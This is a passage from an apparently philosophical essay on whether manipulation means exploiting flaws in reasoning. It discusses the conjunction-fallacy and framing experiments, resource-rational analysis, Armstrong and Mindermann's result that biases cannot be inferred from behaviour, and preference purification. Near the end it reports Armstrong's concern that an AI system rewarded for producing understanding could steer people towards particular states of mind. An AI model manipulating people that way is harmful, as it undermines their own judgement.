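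But a juror might have understood the problem differently. If she took it to mean that 80% of the witness's statements that a cab is blue are true, then 80% is the correct answer by anyone's standard. Her answer alone does not show whether she neglected the base rate or misunderstood the question.

### Linda and the disease problem

Some norms are harder to dispute than the choice of a base rate. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) chose one of the simplest, the conjunction rule. Under this rule, two things together are never more probable than either alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(B). They point out that the rule also holds in several theories of belief that reject standard probability.

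Participants in the experiment read about a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In one version, participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Two of the statements were that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The participants were undergraduates with no background in statistics, graduate and medical students who had taken at least one course in it, and doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses. The great majority thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When people had only those two statements to choose from, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, according to Everyday Statistics' *The Conjunction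 Fallacy*.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the mistake by a heuristic they call representativeness, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a typical case. They asked another 88 undergraduates how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and 85% ranked "feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" second and "bank teller" last. That ranking is reasonable because an extra detail can make a description a better match, even though it can't make the description more likely to be true.

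The most serious doubt here is whether the rule fits the question as participants understood it. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" just above "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the first to mean that she is not active in the movement. On that reading, preferring the second breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman also ran tests in which each participant's list contained either the combined statement or its separate parts, so that nobody could compare them. The combined statement still had the higher average rank in all 12 comparisons, which covered both kinds of test and a similar problem about a man called Bill. The same point appears in a LessWrong post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, about a forecasting experiment in which each group judged only one statement. People who judged the likelihood of a break in diplomatic relations had no reason to read it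 as "a break but no invasion", since nobody had mentioned an invasion to them.

Tests that show each participant only one of the statements remove one misreading, but they also mean that no participant ranks a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. Only the averages of the two groups conflict, and researchers have to infer that individuals in those groups would have contradicted themselves.

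In the disease problem, which has a similar design, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose to save 200 for certain. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

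Each programme saves 200 people on average, so a person could reasonably choose either. But the wording changed which one most students chose. Tversky and Kahneman assumed that rational choices should satisfy "some elementary requirements of consistency and coherence", and they thought this pattern violated them.

Their norm is plausible if the two versions describe the same options. But a student might have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", because officials can often be sure of saving some people without being sure that the rest will die. She might also have read "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On those readings, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, so a change of preference would be reasonable. The experiment shows that wording affects choice, but calling the effect an error also requires a claim about what the students understood.

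### The dispute over norms in psychology

Cohen's objection applied to more than the taxicab problem. He thought that our evidence for norms of reasoning comes from ordinary people's considered intuitions about which inferences are good. If so, experimenters who call ordinary people irrational are relying on a standard drawn from those same people's intuitions, so they can discover lapses from, for example, inattention or limited memory, but not that the underlying human ability to reason is defective.

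Cohen's argument may defend people's general ability to reason but have little bearing on whether they can be manipulated. A manipulator only needs his target to make a mistake at the time, even if her underlying ability is sound. Many people who choose the feminist bank teller accept the conjunction rule once someone explains it. On Cohen's view their choice was a lapse, but an influencer could still have exploited it.

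Gigerenzer has questioned whether people's answers about Linda violate a norm, as he did with framing. Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, lists three of his reasons for hesitating to call such answers errors. First, frequentists take probabilities to be frequencies in a series of cases, so they think a probability about one individual is meaningless and no norm applies to it. Second, statistical norms ignore content and can conflict with norms of conversation. Third, some norms within statistics conflict with each other. Gigerenzer (2001) complains that researchers tend to impose norms "without even looking at the content of the reasoning problem". He wants psychologists to keep using norms but to construct them for the problem at hand, after asking, for instance, which group of cases people had in mind.

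The frequentist objection seems too strong. Suppose a bookmaker sells one ticket that pays £10 if Linda is a bank teller and another that pays £10 if she is a feminist bank teller. The first ticket pays whenever the second does, and also pays if Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist. A customer who understands the terms and pays more for the second ticket has made a mistake, even if it makes no sense to talk about the probability that Linda is a bank teller. A bookmaker who uses the story about her demonstrations to sell the second ticket is exploiting that mistake.

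Gigerenzer's point about content is stronger. He also emphasises that some biases shrink when researchers ask about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a review of their 1996 exchange, Collins sympathises with this work but not with the wish to use it to "pull down" the original findings. The frequency results are compatible with those findings. If people reason better about frequencies than about percentages, an influencer who wants them to reason badly has a reason to give them percentages.

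A more radical proposal is to do psychology without norms. In *Subtracting "ought" from "is"* (2011), Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans criticise "normativism", the idea that we should measure and judge human thinking against a normative system. They argue that psychologists can explain thinking by describing it, and that relying on norms leads psychologists to make bad inferences. For example, a researcher may assume that anyone who gives the approved answer reached it by slow, analytic thought, but people can also guess correctly, or think hard and still get the answer wrong.

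People who study manipulation could easily make a similar mistake. Whether a patient's answer changes with the wording does not show whether he thought carefully.

Other psychologists and philosophers resisted the proposal. Nickerson (2011), in *Norms, goals, and the study of thinking*, found the case for descriptive theories compelling but did not accept the whole argument against norms. *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011) objects that reasoning is a competence, something one can do well or badly, so even identifying it as a subject involves a norm. If Elqayam and Evans are right, psychologists can describe, predict and explain a response without calling it a flaw. The bias-exploitation definition would still require some responses to count as flaws, so its defenders would have to get their standard from somewhere other than psychology.

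### Taking the cost of thinking into account

The norms described so far don't account for the effort of following them. Checking every belief for consistency would take more time than anyone has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes two responses to human limitations. One can keep the demanding standard and accept that people fail to meet it, or one can change the standard.

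Resource-rational analysis is a precise way of changing it. Lieder (2020) redefines rationality as using the cognitive strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited time and computational resources. A strategy is a way of reaching an answer, such as working through all the figures or going by the brand one recognises. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the cost of thinking. In a simple case where only a correct answer is worth anything,

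net value = (probability of a correct answer × value of a correct answer) − cost of thinking.

Suppose a shopper is choosing between two kettles. Comparing them carefully gives her a 95% chance of picking the better one but takes time worth £5 to her. Going by the brand gives her an 85% chance and takes time worth 50p. If picking the better kettle is worth £20, careful comparison has a net value of £14 and the shortcut £16.50. She should use the shortcut, even though she will pick the worse kettle more often. For a purchase where the right choice is worth £200, careful comparison has a net value of £185 and the shortcut £169.50, so she should compare carefully. The two strategies are equally good when the right choice is worth £45.

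On this standard, an error can be systematic and predictable without being a failure of rationality. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that models of this kind can reconcile people's impressive cognitive skills with their apparent irrationality. A claim of bias implies that the person ought to have reasoned differently, and the approach mainly affects this part of the claim. A person may have given a different answer from the one probability theory favours, but if finding the right answer would have taken more time and effort than it was worth, she had no obligation to find it.

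Judging the shopper's reasoning still requires a standard. To apply this one, someone has to decide what a correct answer is, how much it is worth, what her time is worth and which strategies were available to her. The kettle example was easy because I stipulated all four. It is not obvious how to settle them for a patient deciding about surgery, and even less so for a donor looking at a photograph of a child.

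Combining resource-rational analysis with the bias-exploitation definition also has an awkward result. Suppose a manufacturer of bad kettles buys a respected brand name and sells them under it. A shopper goes by the brand, as she should for a £20 decision, and gets a bad kettle. She has used the best strategy available to her, so by this standard there was no flaw to exploit, and the manufacturer doesn't count as manipulating her. The same goes for any trick aimed at a shortcut that is sensible on the whole. Fewer influencers therefore count as manipulators under a more forgiving standard of reasoning.

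A defender of the definition could judge the shopper's particular inference instead of her strategy. The inference would then be flawed because her belief that this kettle is good is false, and a better-informed reasoner would not have formed it. But this standard would count everyone who is misled by false evidence as reasoning badly, including Rovane's umbrella owner, who drew a sensible conclusion from an umbrella stand that someone had tampered with. It may be better to accept that the manufacturer deceives the shopper without exploiting a flaw. If the shortcut stops being reliable and she learns that it has, continuing to rely on it will be a flaw.

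### The surgeon's choice of words

By the standard of invariance, the surgeon's patient makes a mistake if his answer depends on whether she tells him the survival rate or the mortality rate. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* includes a similar medical case among its examples of framing, in which people hear either how many patients will be alive after five years or how many will be dead.

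But besides the figure, the patient learns that the surgeon chose to express it in terms of survival. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this choice can be relevant to his decision. Two descriptions are *logically* equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are *information* equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to his decision from the speaker's choice of one over the other. Sher and McKenzie argue that a framing effect shows irrationality only when the descriptions are information equivalent.

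Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the example of ground beef, which people rate more highly when the label describes it as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". A common explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. The alternative is that "75% lean" suggests that beef is typically less lean than this. A shopper who does not know how much fat to expect would be sensible to take that into account.

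Something similar may happen in the surgeon's office. Suppose her patient thinks it equally likely that she favours the operation and that she does not. Suppose also that surgeons who favour an operation give the survival rate 80% of the time, and those who do not favour it give the survival rate 40% of the time. When he hears the survival rate, he should raise the probability that she favours it from 50% to

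(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%.

She knows more about surgery than he does, so her opinion is a reason for him to agree, and he has correctly inferred that she thinks the operation is best for him. If this is why he agrees, she has not exploited a flaw in his reasoning, and the earlier claim that the extra agreement comes from "something other than a reason" was premature.

This defence depends on how surgeons talk and how patients respond. It fails if surgeons give the survival rate equally often whether or not they favour the operation, as they would if the hospital required them all to read the figure from a card. With 80% in both places, the calculation gives 50%, and the patient learns nothing from her choice of words. The defence also fails if he already knows that she recommends the operation, because he then learns nothing new about her opinion from her wording. Even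 if the wording is informative, he may respond too strongly. A hint about what a surgeon thinks might justify a little more confidence in the operation, but not enough to outweigh a serious objection he already had.

The defence also fails if the patient is not drawing an inference at all. Leong (2017) contrasts information leakage with two explanations that would make framing effects irrational. In one, the words call up good or bad associations. In the other, a positive description leads people to look first for favourable evidence, and so to retrieve more of it. A patient who agrees for either reason has not treated the surgeon's wording as evidence of her opinion, even if it was good evidence.

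Researchers could help separate these explanations by telling participants that a coin toss determined the wording. The wording would then carry no information about the speaker, and a reasonable listener should ignore it. If the effect disappeared, that would support information leakage. If it remained, some of it would have to come from something else, perhaps associations or a habit of treating wording as a hint even when it isn't one. The habit might be resource-rational in ordinary conversation, where people seldom choose their wording at random.

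In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Neil Levy defends nudges on related grounds. He denies that they bypass reasoning, and argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to psychological mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. Critics of nudging, according to The Philosophers' Magazine, think that we respect people's autonomy by giving them reasons, and that nudges fail to do this because they take advantage of heuristics and biases. Levy argues instead that refusing to nudge threatens autonomy, because it deprives people of good reasons for acting.

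A pension scheme that enrols new employees unless they opt out might work this way. An employee who does not opt out may be treating the default as advice from someone who has thought about pensions more than she has. If the employer chose the default because it suits most employees, she has a reason to accept it, and her tendency to go along with defaults has led her to respond to that reason.

The defence does not extend to every default, because a mechanism that responds to reasons can also respond to things that only resemble them. If an airline's website adds travel insurance to every booking because the insurance is profitable, the default looks like advice but isn't. A customer who accepts it may be reasoning sensibly from a misleading sign, in which case the airline has deceived her, or she may just be too tired to untick the box. Levy restricts his claim to well-designed nudges,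 and deciding which nudges are well designed requires a view about what reasons people have.

Ms Jackson's doctor gave her the mortality rate because he wanted her to refuse the treatment. If she inferred from his wording that he thought it too dangerous for her, her inference was reasonable but its conclusion was false, because his actual concern was scarce resources. He misled her about his opinion without exploiting a flaw in her reasoning. If the word "die" simply frightened her, Gorin's description of the case is correct and the doctor exploited a mistake. He says the same thing for the same purpose in both cases, so it would be strange to condemn him much less in the first.

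The surgeon is in a similar position, except that her patient would be right about what she thinks. She may not know why more patients agree when they hear the survival rate. One patient takes her wording as advice and gives it about as much weight as it deserves. Another agrees because he likes the sound of "survival". Both agree to the operation after hearing the same words, but on the bias-exploitation definition she manipulates only the second.

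## Why behaviour alone cannot show that someone is biased

An observer who only watched the two patients agree to the operation could not tell which of them the surgeon had manipulated. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that she could not tell which patient reasons badly even if she knew how each would respond to any wording, from any speaker, about any decision. On their account, she would also have to assume something about what the patients want or how well they reason.

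Inverse reinforcement learning is a group of machine-learning methods for working out a person's goals from her behaviour. These methods usually assume that people do what is best for their goals, perhaps with some random slips. But people's mistakes are often systematic, and a method that allows only for random slips will treat a regular mistake as a sign of what the person wants. For example, it might infer that someone who always leaves too late for the station likes missing trains.

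### Goals, planners and policies

A *policy* is a complete description of what a person would do in every situation that could arise. A *reward function* represents her goals by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A *planner* is a rule that turns goals into a policy, and it contains both her good reasoning and her biases. If π is the policy, R the reward function and p the planner, then

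p(R) = π.

The observer knows π and has to work out p and R. This is a little like having to work out two numbers when you know only that they add up to ten.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any goals, some planner turns those goals into that policy. They prove it with a planner that ignores its goals and always produces the policy in question. They assume that the observer knows the person's policy and surroundings perfectly but knows nothing in advance about the planner, so she has to consider even very strange ones.

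Three strange pairs of planner and goals matter for the rest of the argument. Suppose the person is called Ruth.

1. Ruth is perfectly rational. Her goals give a score of 1 to whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and she always picks the action with the highest score.
2. Ruth is indifferent. She has no goals, and her planner would produce the same behaviour whatever goals she had.
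3. Ruth is perfectly anti-rational. Her goals are those of the perfectly rational Ruth with the signs reversed, and she always picks the action with the lowest score.

The rational Ruth and the indifferent Ruth never make a mistake, while every choice the anti-rational Ruth makes is a mistake. All three behave identically in every possible situation, so watching Ruth in more situations cannot rule any of them out.

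Someone who knew Ruth's behaviour perfectly could therefore still serve her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly by *regret*, the difference between the best result available for her goals and the result she gets. Suppose a helper must order her either cake or salad, and one of them scores 1 and the other −1. If he always orders cake, the regret may be as high as 2. If he tosses a coin, the expected score is 0 and the regret is 1, which is the best he can guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a "no free lunch" theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the helper does, Ruth might have goals for which the regret is at least half the worst possible. This again assumes that he knows nothing about how her goals relate to her behaviour.

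### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

These pairs look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make the principle precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

By this measure, none of the extreme pairs can be much more complicated than the true pair. Applying the planner to the goals in any pair that fits Ruth's behaviour gives her policy, and a few more lines of program turn that policy into any of the extreme pairs. The razor therefore gives the true pair a slight advantage at best. Another rival is the true pair with both signs reversed, which adds only two minus signs to the program. In this pair, Ruth has the opposite of her real goals and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goals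 it has.

Both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps such as reversing a sign or finding the highest score take little code. One could invent a language in which a single symbol stood for the true pair, making that pair the simplest, but only someone who already knew Ruth's goals could design it. The assumption therefore seems mild, although there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

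Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the extreme ones, in which case the razor would lead to a false explanation. Their main reason is that the true pair has to include the exact strength of each of Ruth's biases. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods was affected by irrelevant numbers, the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The extreme pairs need no such detail about which of her choices are mistakes.

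One might object that the conjecture is false, because the shortest program for Ruth's behaviour probably takes her goals and plans as she does, so anyone who found the program would find the true pair inside it. Even then, the razor would barely favour the true pair over the reversed pair, which would be almost as short.

Another objection is that such a general argument would also discredit Occam's razor in physics, where one can make two changes to a theory that cancel each other out. But a physicist can usually ignore the difference between theories that predict the same observations. So can someone who only wants to imitate Ruth, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about inferred preferences in general. Whether an advertiser exploited Ruth, however, depends on which pair is the true one, so someone who wants to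 know that cannot ignore the difference.

### An advertisement for cake

Suppose Ruth walks past a bakery every day without going in. One day there is a poster of a cake in the window, and she buys a slice. Suppose we also know that she would always buy cake when the poster is up and walk past when it is not. Each row of the following table fits that behaviour exactly.

| What Ruth wants | How she reasons | What the poster did | Did it exploit a flaw? |
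|---|---|---|---|
| To stay healthy | Well, except that pictures of food make her impulsive | Set off her impulsiveness | Yes |
| To eat cake | Well, but without the poster she does not know the bakery has any | Informed her | No |
| Cake when there is a poster, and no cake otherwise | Perfectly | Gave her an occasion for cake | No |
| Nothing | Not at all, as her responses are fixed | Triggered a response | No, as she makes no mistake |
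| No cake when there is a poster, and cake otherwise | As badly as possible | Led her into a new mistake | Yes |

The last three rows are the extreme pairs again, and nobody would defend them. But sensible people could disagree about the first two, and the bias-exploitation definition gives opposite verdicts on the same poster depending on which row is right. The baker manipulated Ruth by exploiting her impulsiveness if she wants to be healthy, but he only told her where to get cake if that is what she wants.

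Suppose a friend tells Ruth that the bakery sells cake, and she still walks past until the poster goes up. Ignorance no longer looks like a good explanation, but she may want cake and forget about it until something reminds her, or she may enjoy it more after looking at a picture of it. We can rule these out only by assuming something about her memory or what affects her enjoyment. Similarly, the coin-toss experiment on framing shows irrationality only if patients have no reason to care about the wording for its own sake.

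In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann propose a way to distinguish informative advertisements from manipulative ones once we know a person's goals. An influencer *overrides* Ruth's goals if he puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret. If she wants to be healthy, so that walking past scores 1 and buying cake scores 0, the poster produces a regret of 1. If she wants cake, the scores are reversed and the poster produces no regret.

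Those verdicts are the expected ones, but the definition also has the odd consequence that a baker can override Ruth's goals by doing nothing. If she wants cake and he does not put up a poster, she walks past with a regret of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that, because there is no natural default, failing to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding her goals. Their definition is closer to an outcome account than to a process account, because it measures only how well she achieves her goals. Even so, it cannot be applied until someone has said what she wants.

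### Removing errors in welfare economics

Economists have met the same difficulty in measuring people's welfare. They have traditionally measured it by how far people get what they prefer, and inferred those preferences from people's choices. But when people choose differently depending on how the options are presented, their choices do not reveal one consistent set of preferences. A common response is *preference purification*, which treats the inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly.

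Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this method in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), and one of their examples shows how hard it is to apply. Experimenters asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and gave other students a mug and asked what they would sell it for. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money. The median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Being told that one owns a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so something has apparently gone wrong. But we cannot tell from the inconsistency whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

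A shop could use this effect by letting customers take a mug home before they decide whether to pay $6 for it. If the mug is really worth $3.12 to a customer, the shop has exploited her reluctance to give things up, but if it is worth $7.12, the trial has helped her to appreciate it. We can't tell which has happened without knowing her true preference, and her choices are consistent with either.

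Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is better for a person without appealing to true preferences. Roughly, they count one option as better for her than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Consider someone who would value the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and at $7.12 as a seller. She always prefers the mug to $2 and always prefers $10 to the mug. Between $3.12 and $7.12 her choices conflict, so the criterion doesn't rank the mug against the money. It therefore can't settle whether she is better off with one of the shop's $6 mugs or with the $6.

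To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel propose leaving out "suspect" choices, such as those made by people who have misperceived their options. They define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that the person's choices in other situations contradict. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know the traffic comes from the right. This is a mistake by that definition, and it is hard to imagine any of the visitors disagreeing.

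Ruth's case is harder to settle in this way. Suppose that at breakfast she would choose no cake for that afternoon, but at four o'clock she chooses cake. One could disregard the later choice because temptation has distorted it, or the earlier one because people appreciate pleasures properly only when they are close. Bernheim and Rangel discuss both views and write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". They suggest using evidence from psychology and neuroscience to identify suspect choices, but someone must still decide which processes make a choice suspect.

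Infante and colleagues go further and doubt that people always have a true preference to recover. They imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that he has unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not determine which is better for him, he can take whichever is more prominent without breaking any principle of good reasoning. Purification assumes that removing Joe's errors would reveal a rational agent inside him whose preferences do not depend on the display. Infante and colleagues find no psychological basis for believing that this agent exists.

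*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. This may remove the need for an inner agent, but consistency would not determine what the mug is worth, since a person could consistently value it at either price.

Some errors are easier to identify because nobody doubts what people want. Infante and colleagues allow that when suppliers sell exactly the same energy under complicated tariffs, it is reasonable to say that customers who fail to choose the cheapest are making a mistake. The standard for judging them comes from the assumption that they would rather pay less for the same thing, which is so uncontroversial that it is easy to overlook. On almost any view, a supplier who complicated its tariffs to confuse these customers would be exploiting a flaw.

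### What other evidence would add

Ruth may say afterwards that she wishes she had not bought the cake. If we conclude from this that she wanted to be healthy, we are assuming that her later judgement has more authority than her earlier one, and that her regret reflects what she wants and not, for example, embarrassment about eating cake in front of the person asking. Her words are also part of her behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even when the observer knows everything she would say.

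People's opinions of their own rationality can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational way to choose between certain gambles, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. Asking Ruth which of her choices should count raises a related problem, because her answer is another choice. Bernheim and Rangel point out that nothing in the choices themselves gives this one priority, and that ranking it against the others would take yet another choice, and so on without end.

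Still, regret is often good evidence. It is most convincing when Ruth reports a specific error, such as misreading the price, because then we need only assume that she wanted to know what she was paying. A general wish for more willpower is weaker evidence, because its strength depends more on which of her judgements we trust.

We might learn more about whether someone is biased from how their brain works than from their behaviour, since two people can do the same thing by different processes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, though Bob's confident play suggests that his may be even stronger. She may stay in because she wants to win money and is relying on her cards, which make a win likely, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and is relying on his confidence, which makes a loss likely. If Alice were a computer program,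 we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is high, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is low.

This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Brains have no labels, so a neuroscientist has to decide which activity counts as a belief and which as a goal. For example, Bernheim and Rangel argue in their work on addiction that repeated drug use makes a brain system that predicts rewards malfunction when an addict sees things she associates with the drug, and that we should therefore disregard the choices she makes then. Calling this a malfunction implies a view about what the system ought to do. No brain scan could establish that view, though it is plausible, since a system that predicts rewards should presumably predict them accurately.

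Researchers might instead learn a person's biases from tasks in which they know her goals, then use what they learn to interpret her other behaviour. If Ruth often misses the cheapest energy tariff, she may also choose badly among complicated phone contracts. This method assumes that the researchers are right about her goals in the first tasks, and that her biases are the same in both kinds of task. The doubts about how participants understood the Linda question concerned the first assumption. The second may be wrong because someone who cannot compare tariffs may still be good at choosing cake.

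The technical results on learning biases are mixed. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports an attempt to learn a person's planner from data without assuming which bias she has. Learning the planner could give better estimates of her goals than assuming the wrong bias. But the method had to replace an exact model of planning with an approximate one, and this lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained.

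Even knowing the kind of bias may not be enough to work out someone's goals from their behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents whose preferences between earlier and later rewards can change as the rewards get closer, as Ruth's do between breakfast and four o'clock. It finds that the behaviour of such agents generally does not reveal enough about their goals to identify the best policy for them.

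More positive results depend on stronger assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who starts out making mistakes and improves with practice. They prove that some methods can infer her goals if her learning follows certain patterns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards can be identified exactly if we already know of a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. For Ruth, we would need to know of a way of behaving that was worth exactly nothing to her whatever situation she was in.

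A last possibility is to interpret people charitably, as mostly reasonable and wanting sensible things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an "intentional stance", in which we predict what someone will do by treating her as rational and asking what she ought to believe. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts this with a "preference stance", whose purpose is to find out what people want so that we can help them get it. Successful predictions do not show that someone has taken the right preference stance, because the rational and anti-rational Ruths are equally predictable.

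Interpreting people charitably means assuming that they usually have some success in pursuing what they want, which rules out the anti-rational Ruth. Charity is less useful for choosing between the first two rows of the cake table. We can be charitable about Ruth's reasoning by supposing that she wants cake, or about her goals by supposing that she wants to be healthy, if we think health matters more. If we were charitable enough about everyone's reasoning, we would never find a flaw for anyone to exploit.

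Judgements about bias need not be arbitrary, however. People often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough to let AI systems infer the rest from data. People who share the assumptions, as with energy tariffs, can apply the bias-exploitation definition without much trouble, but more data about the target's behaviour will not settle a disagreement between people who hold different ones.

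### Explanation and manipulation

Armstrong, who denied any boundary between manipulation and explanation in the Alignment Forum post, draws a related conclusion about manipulation. He argues that an honest explainer simplifies, leaves out details, stresses whatever will help the listener and plays down what would be confusing, and that a skilled manipulator does all of these things too. Truthfulness does not separate them, because someone can mislead a listener with true statements in a well-chosen order.

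The remaining difference seems to be whether the listener ends up with a better understanding, which Armstrong thinks is very hard to measure. He adds that an AI system rewarded for producing understanding would have a reason to steer people towards particular states of mind, which is what we were worried about. He concludes that we probably cannot usefully specify manipulation without using some of our values, though we could still ban certain extreme practices.

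A critic replied that Armstrong had shown only that naive attempts to specify manipulation fail. Showing that no specification exists is much harder, and the critic thought it plausible that one does. This seems right as far as it goes. The theorem about planners and goals does not rule out a specification, because it concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, and a specification could use other information.

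The same critic doubted that better understanding is enough to rule out manipulation. Suppose a saver believes that one account pays 1% interest and another pays 2%, when in fact they pay 0.5% and 0.67%. A salesman for the first account shows her that the second pays only 0.67%. Her beliefs are now more accurate, but because she still thinks the first account pays 1%, she chooses it and earns less than she would have from the second. If the salesman planned this, the critic would call it manipulation, even though she reasons correctly from what she believes.

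The example supports part of Armstrong's view, because we can say the salesman left her worse off only if we assume she wants the higher rate. That assumption is safe for savings accounts, but when Anna decides which facts about fetal development to tell Bob, it is much less clear what would count as leaving him better or worse off.

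## Whose standard of good reasoning should count

Even if an observer knew exactly what a target wanted, he would need a standard for judging her reasoning, and it matters whose standard he uses. Three cases illustrate this.

- **The astrologer.** She persuades a client to turn down a job because of his horoscope. She sincerely believes in horoscopes, and so does he.
- **The swindler.** An investment fund pays him for each new customer. He persuades a retired teacher to move her savings into it from one company's shares, arguing that a spread of similar companies carries less risk for about the same expected return. He thinks this is a clever-sounding fallacy, but the argument is sound.
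- **The gambler.** Red has come up six times running at roulette, and he believes that black is now due. He would defend this rule to anyone who asked. A casino host who knows better agrees with him, and he raises his stake from £10 to £100. On a wheel with 18 black pockets out of 37, the chance of black is about 49% after any run of reds, so his average loss on the bet rises from 27p to £2.70.

One could judge these cases by the influencer's standard, an objective standard, the target's present standard, or the standard the target would accept under *idealised conditions*. Idealised conditions are imagined circumstances, such as having full information and time to reflect, in which a person's verdict counts as authoritative.

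| Standard | Does the astrologer manipulate? | Does the swindler? | Does the casino host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The influencer's | No, as she believes in horoscopes | Yes, as he thinks his argument is bad | Yes, as he knows black is not due |
| An objective one | Yes, if horoscopes are no guide to jobs | No, as the argument is sound | Yes, as the rule is false |
| The target's, at present | No, as the client accepts horoscopes | No, as the teacher accepts the argument | No, as the gambler accepts the rule |
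| The target's, under idealised conditions | Yes, if the client would give up astrology | No, if the teacher would still agree | Yes, if the gambler would give up the rule |

### The influencer's standard

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. This is a *trickery account*, which treats lying as one kind of manipulation. A liar tries to induce a false belief, while other manipulators try to induce an irrational desire, an inappropriate emotion or too much attention to something irrelevant.

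Noggle's account is closely related to the bias-exploitation definition, but it defines manipulation by the state of mind the influencer is aiming for rather than by how he gets the target there. Gorin's doctor exploited a framing effect to help a depressed patient choose what she herself judged best. He was not trying to leave her with a faulty state of mind, so on Noggle's account he did not manipulate her. Noggle calls such influence "non-rational counselling". His examples include someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves.

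Anyone who defends a trickery account still has to say what the ideals are. Noggle admits that nobody has a procedure for deciding which facts are relevant to a choice, or whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He therefore uses the influencer's view of what is ideal for the target as the standard. On his account, an influencer acts manipulatively if and only if he intends to move the target away from what he himself thinks she ought to believe, want or feel.

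Noggle gives two reasons for this choice. It keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since a person lies when he asserts something he believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. It also means that the influencer can always know whether he is acting manipulatively, and Noggle sees little sense in prohibiting something that people cannot tell they are doing.

If we accept this answer, we don't have to prove anything about good reasoning. To decide whether Mike manipulated Janice, we only have to find out how guilty he thinks she should feel about taking her holiday, not how guilty she actually should feel. If he sincerely believes she ought to feel dreadful, he did not act manipulatively. Noggle accepts similar verdicts about a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears and a sincere advertiser who appeals to something other than reason. He compares them to an eccentric who preaches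 that the earth is flat, who is wrong but not lying. We can still condemn the racist for his racism, which may make him worse than a manipulator who only pretends to share it.

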